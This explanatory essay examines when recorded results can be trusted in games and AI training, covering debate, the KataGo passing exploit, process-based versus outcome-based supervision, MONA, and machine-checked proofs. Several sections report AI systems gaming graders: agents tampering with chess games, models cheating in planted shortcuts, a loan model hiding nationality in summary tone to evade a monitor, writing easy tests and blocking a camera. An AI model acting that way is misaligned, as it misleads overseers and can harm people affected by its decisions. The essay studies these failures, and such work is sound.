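Miller and colleagues didn't run the experiment. In 2023, members of the forum LessWrong began playing informal games with a similar setup, called Deception Chess. A weaker player got advice from several stronger human players, some of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. Human advisers are much closer to the player in strength than a modern chess program would be, so these games can't show how well people would cope with deceptive advice from a superhuman system.

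### Debate between two programs

Miller and colleagues also suggest letting a friendly and a deceptive adviser argue in front of the player. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people. Two systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The systems may give the same answer, so neither has to lie.

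The full case for an answer may involve a vast tree of arguments, objections and replies, but the judge sees only one line through it. That line can be enough to judge the answer because each debater has a reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. So that the judge doesn't have to check a thousand numbers, Alice must say how many of her primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her total is wrong, so at least one of these figures is wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, points it out. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about ten rounds they are disagreeing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

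The general form is close to the procedure for solving a game by working backward. Let q be the question and H the judge's verdict on a finished debate. Alice can win if:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice has a winning strategy in a debate with Bob if she can make an opening statement and then answer whatever he says, so that the judge eventually accepts her case. Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One of these problems is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

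Irving and colleagues also use Go as their main analogy. If AlphaZero recommends a move, nobody weaker than AlphaZero can judge it directly. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with its best countermove, and the two can play on until the game ends. A novice can then count the score. This game is one path through a tree of possible games that is far too large to inspect, but they argue that it is evidence about the whole tree if both players are strong enough.

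Even in Go, the result of a game is limited evidence, since the player who was right about the first move can still lose because of a later mistake. A game also exposes a flaw only if the opponent can find it. A copy of the same program may not, because the two may share a blind spot, such as KataGo's with rings of stones.

The analogy between debate and Go has a bigger problem when the debate isn't about a game. The judge decides who wins, so the verdict isn't ground truth the way a Go score is. If the judge is wrong, the wrong debater wins, and training rewards whatever persuaded the judge.

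Irving and colleagues discuss several ways this could go wrong. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. They may not understand the concepts that a good argument requires. Many real questions also depend on weighing several pieces of weak evidence together, which is difficult when a debate follows only one line of argument. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, acknowledges that people might be poor judges of even the simplest facts in dispute.

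"AI Safety via Debate" tested the method with a simple program as the judge. Two debaters, one of whom had to lie, saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was by revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, which couldn't see the rest. With six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This is encouraging, but the images had correct labels, and the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel.

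In later experiments with people and language models as judges, debate has mostly made the judges more accurate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of these positive results. The exceptions were in experiments with fewer rounds or a smaller gap between what the debaters and the judge knew.

The experiments with human debaters also exposed a problem called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a flaw that neither debater has enough computation to find. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong. Under the usual rules, the dishonest debater then wins.

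The prime-counting debate avoids this problem because Bob can count the primes in each half himself, so he always knows where the lie is. Buhl and colleagues favour a new format in which one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other assigns each claim a probability. They designed it to stop obfuscated arguments from being a winning strategy. It works only if small changes in those probabilities don't greatly change the answer.

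The format would also need human judgements that reward correct answers reliably enough, and some assurance that the systems aren't deliberately avoiding strong arguments during training. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get that assurance, and they don't think anyone can currently make a strong case for an AI system's safety on this basis.

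## When a recorded result can be trusted, in games and beyond

Debate needs a human judge because most questions have no score to count. Go does have one, but its result can serve as ground truth only under five conditions:

1. The rules determine the result completely.
2. The player can't alter the record of the result.
3. Results arrive soon, and the game can be repeated.
4. Losing does no harm.
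5. The result is all that anyone wants from the player.

Vague rules or an altered record can make a result wrong. If results come slowly or losses cause harm, nobody can collect enough results. Even a correct result may not measure what people care about.

AlphaGo Zero's training met all five conditions, so millions of results could correct its estimates. But the conditions can fail, sometimes even in Go.

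### Winning by passing

Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo by exploiting how computers score a finished board. In one game it secured a corner and left some stones in an area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

Human players would have scored that game the other way. When people finish a game, they agree which stones are dead (unable to escape capture) and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee. KataGo's games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which dead stones stay on the board. AlphaGo Zero also trained with Tromp-Taylor rules.

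Suppose White surrounds 60 empty points and one hopeless black stone. Human players would remove the stone and give White all 61 points. Tromp-Taylor rules give Black one point for the stone and give White nothing for the empty points, because they touch both colours. Wang and colleagues' version of the rules removed such stones only where the surrounding group would be safe even if its owner passed on every turn.

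The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training for 0.3% as many steps. The researchers had turned off KataGo's optional human-style features, which counts against some people's suspicion that it was following a human custom of passing in won positions. KataGo also receives the scoring rules as an input, and it had trained on this rule set at least as often as on any other. That was still only a few percent of its training data, or perhaps 10–20% counting nearly identical rules.

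The wins were real, because the rules were settled before the game and KataGo could have kept playing and captured the stray stones. But human amateurs beat the adversary easily, and its wins at computer-scored Go aren't evidence that it would win if people decided which stones were dead.

The flaw was also easy to fix. The researchers stopped KataGo from passing unless its only legal moves were inside territory it couldn't lose. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo remained about as strong as before. The later attack on rings of stones was much harder to defend against, and it wins by actually capturing stones rather than through a scoring technicality.

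### Changing the record

KataGo's opponents could only place a stone or pass, so they could not change the score except by playing. A language model acting as an agent may have access to the computer that runs the game. When researchers told such agents to win at chess, some agents tampered with the game instead of playing it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) mentions earlier experiments in which models gamed chess and tic-tac-toe settings.

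A win obtained this way isn't evidence of chess skill. In chess, a separate program can guard against this by keeping the list of moves, checking that each one is legal, and working out the result itself. Few other tasks leave such a complete record.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted illegitimate shortcuts in 21 text-based games to measure how often models cheat. Twelve language models used them in 17.2% of runs on average. In follow-up experiments, most models cheated more as the games got harder, and a model that had cheated once usually did so again in later games. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

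Training can make this problem worse. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that rewards successful answers. They tested the models on tasks that offered a high score for doing something unintended, such as recording an invalid sale to reach a sales quota. In all four pairs, the model did this more often after reinforcement learning, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

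One possible reason is that training teaches a model to infer what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model aimed at getting a high grade behaves just like one aimed at doing the task properly, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. In Go the two goals coincide, since the grade depends only on who won.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The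 table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

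The experiment is good evidence that rewarding recorded success can teach a model to follow whoever keeps the record, though the strength of the trend varied between tests and the experiment doesn't show how OpenAI's released o3 model would behave. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

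### Slow results and harmful losses

If each of the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first training run had taken a year, and a thousand could be played at once, the training would have lasted 4,900 years.

Some results take much longer than a year. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun say that collecting results for tasks like predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines is somewhere between expensive and impossible. Researchers also can't repeat the test from the same starting point, as they can with a chess position. If a government adopts a policy and the economy grows, nobody can rerun the same decade without the policy.

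Early in training, AlphaGo Zero played at random and lost constantly, but each loss used up only some computing time. A medical system that learned this way would have to give patients bad advice to find out that it was bad, and some of the harm would be permanent. Training in a simulator avoids this, but then the results depend on the simulator's accuracy.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest that one advantage of slow results could be that they limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. For example, a new drug still needs real-world trials even if an AI system helps design it.

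### When winning isn't enough

The computer game StarCraft has a fairly clear definition of winning, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may assume unstated limits, such as how many actions a player can take per minute. A program that issues commands faster than any human could win without a better strategy. The win would count under the game's rules, but it would be poor evidence that the program was a better strategist.

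Chess can fail to meet this condition too. A student who wants to learn the truth about a position would be better off with a program that always plays sound moves than with one that wins more games by setting traps.

Outside games, the recorded result is often a stand-in for what people want, and training can widen the gap between the two. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model against a faulty answer checker, whose verdict was the recorded result. The share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

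### The case for rewarding results

AI researchers disagree about whether to train systems on results or on human judgements of the systems' behaviour. Silver, who helped develop AlphaGo, and Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for training on results.

Silver and Sutton object mainly to what they call human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates a system's proposed action before anyone has seen its consequences. Training then favours the actions that experts rate highly, so it doesn't reward the system for finding a strategy that is better than the experts realise. Silver and Sutton argue that this usually limits performance, and that going far beyond human knowledge requires rewards that come from the environment itself.

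Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained only on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past these ideas by running experiments and looking at the results, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do the same.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, learned to write formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

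Rewarding results can still involve people. Someone can taste a cake and report whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users choose a goal, such as getting fitter, and having a neural network turn measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. Users would report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward if it was encouraging the wrong behaviour.

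This argument is strong where the conditions for trusting a result hold, and AlphaGo's move 37 is a good example of a move that expert ratings could have prevented. But Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind didn't move from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended ones. Their list of possible rewards includes profit, exam results and likes, and a system could increase any of these in ways nobody wants. They admit that correcting the reward over time doesn't guarantee that it will match what people want.

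### The case for judging the process

The alternative is to reward a system for steps that make sense in advance. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* traces the idea to Stuhlmüller and Byun's work at Ought, a research organisation. It adds that the writer Holden Karnofsky, who later discussed the idea, got it mainly from Paul Christiano, the researcher who had compared AlphaGo Zero with his own training scheme.

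Ought illustrates the difference with an AI business adviser, which could be trained in two ways. One is to train it on the returns from its trades, product launches and hiring decisions, so that it learns to do whatever looks good in hindsight. The other is to train it to choose actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to examine them thoroughly.

People often rely on the second kind of judgement. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that this approach can handle tasks whose results come too late to learn from. It also gives a system less reason to tamper with the measurement of its results, because its reward doesn't depend on those results.

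Judging the process doesn't always reduce performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a model trained to judge each step of a solution was more reliable than one trained on whether the final answer was right. OpenAI didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

But Stuhlmüller and Byun also explain why training on results tends to win. Whatever measure a developer chooses, training the whole system to improve on it will almost always produce a better score than keeping every part understandable. They note that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training in which a program checks each answer has driven the recent progress of reasoning models.

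### Loans, tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way of combining the two approaches. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it as well as its own:

credit for step i = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

Here rᵢ is the reward at step i, and T is the last step. Their method, MONA, removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval, aᵢ, which estimates how useful the step will be:

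credit for step i = rᵢ + aᵢ

The overseer has to give this approval without seeing what the step leads to. The system can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality 100% of the time.

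With ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, and was hardly ever penalised. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, a summary for a Welsh teacher with $61,468 in income and $61,113 in expenses described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income.

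The formulas show why this happened. Suppose a correct decision earns a reward of 1, and a slanted summary raises the chance of a correct decision from 70% to 100% while avoiding the penalty. Ordinary training then gives the slanted summary 0.3 more credit on average. Under MONA, the summary's credit depends only on the check for nationality, so slanting it earns no extra credit. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.

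The two other experiments involved results that the system could influence:

- A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its recorded score was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.
- An agent in a simple simulated world earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the task after one box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

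In the loan experiment, the recorded results were accurate, but people also wanted the decisions to ignore nationality. In the other two experiments, the system got a better score by changing how its work was measured.

Farquhar and colleagues designed all three experiments to make cheating possible, and the language-model tasks had only two steps, so the experiments don't show how often such cheating happens in practice. MONA can't stop cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected test answers. It also works only if the approval is independent of the results. When the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would decide the loan, the model wrote slanted summaries again.

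### What to do about a strategy nobody understands

MONA has a drawback. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for a system trained this way to play AlphaGo's move 37, because human overseers wouldn't have seen the move's advantages in advance. Judging a stronger player by convention has the same problem.

They accept this drawback because a strategy nobody understands could be good in a way humans have missed, or bad in a way the reward fails to detect. The final score in Go can help distinguish the two, but the data in the loan experiment couldn't, because the slanted summaries did lead to more decisions that counted as correct under that data.

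Silver and Sutton would adjust the reward when people notice a problem. This should work if the problem is obvious, such as a fitness plan that leaves its user exhausted. It would be much less likely to work for the loans, where the monitor for nationality detected almost nothing. Someone would have to think of changing the applicant's nationality and comparing the decisions.

Judging the process isn't automatically safe either, although Stuhlmüller and Byun describe it as "safety by construction". *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* trained small models on decisions whose answers and explanations a program could check exactly. Rewarding only the answer stopped providing useful feedback within a few training steps. But when the researchers replaced the exact check of the explanation with one that was too lenient, the models learned to exploit it, and their true scores fell in every repeated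 run.

For chess or Go, giving up the results would sacrifice good moves for little benefit. For loans or medical advice, it may be reasonable to miss a brilliant strategy to avoid a harmful one that no one can detect. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose risks they consider limited, and would try better monitoring first. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

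### What a machine-checked proof adds

Mathematics offers a kind of result that is stronger than a win. In November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output always lies between 0 and 1. As Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, state it, every such polynomial p of degree d has a variable whose influence is at least:

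poly(Var(p)/d)

Var(p) measures how much the output varies, a variable's influence measures how much changing that variable affects the output, and "poly" stands for some fixed polynomial. Roughly, if a low-degree polynomial's output varies a lot, at least one input must noticeably affect it by itself.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the proof rules out a quantum algorithm that answers yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than any ordinary algorithm needs.

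Turturean (2026) reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that the main theorem and a corollary have proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before it.

The theorem covers polynomials with any number of variables, so there are infinitely many cases. Someone could test a million polynomials, find an influential variable in each, and still not know whether the next would have one. Similarly, a program that has won a million games may lose the next to an opponent who tries something new. The Lean proof covers every polynomial, just as the proof that checkers is a draw covers every reply an opponent could make.

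A machine-checked proof also avoids much of the dispute over whether to judge results or the process. A program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem can reward a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, which makes it more reliable than a human reader, who may overlook a mistake. Aaronson had written about an earlier attempt to prove the conjecture in 2019, which turned out to be wrong.

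People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant to prove. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote them in Lean, but the human author checked the main definitions and statements. If a definition were wrong, Lean could correctly verify a different theorem from the one intended. Similarly, the first adversary against KataGo won under scoring rules that most Go players don't use.

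A checked proof may not help people understand why a theorem is true. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. For the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, Blanc and colleagues studied the proof and published an explanation in four main steps. The Lean proof would still be valid even if their explanation contained a mistake.
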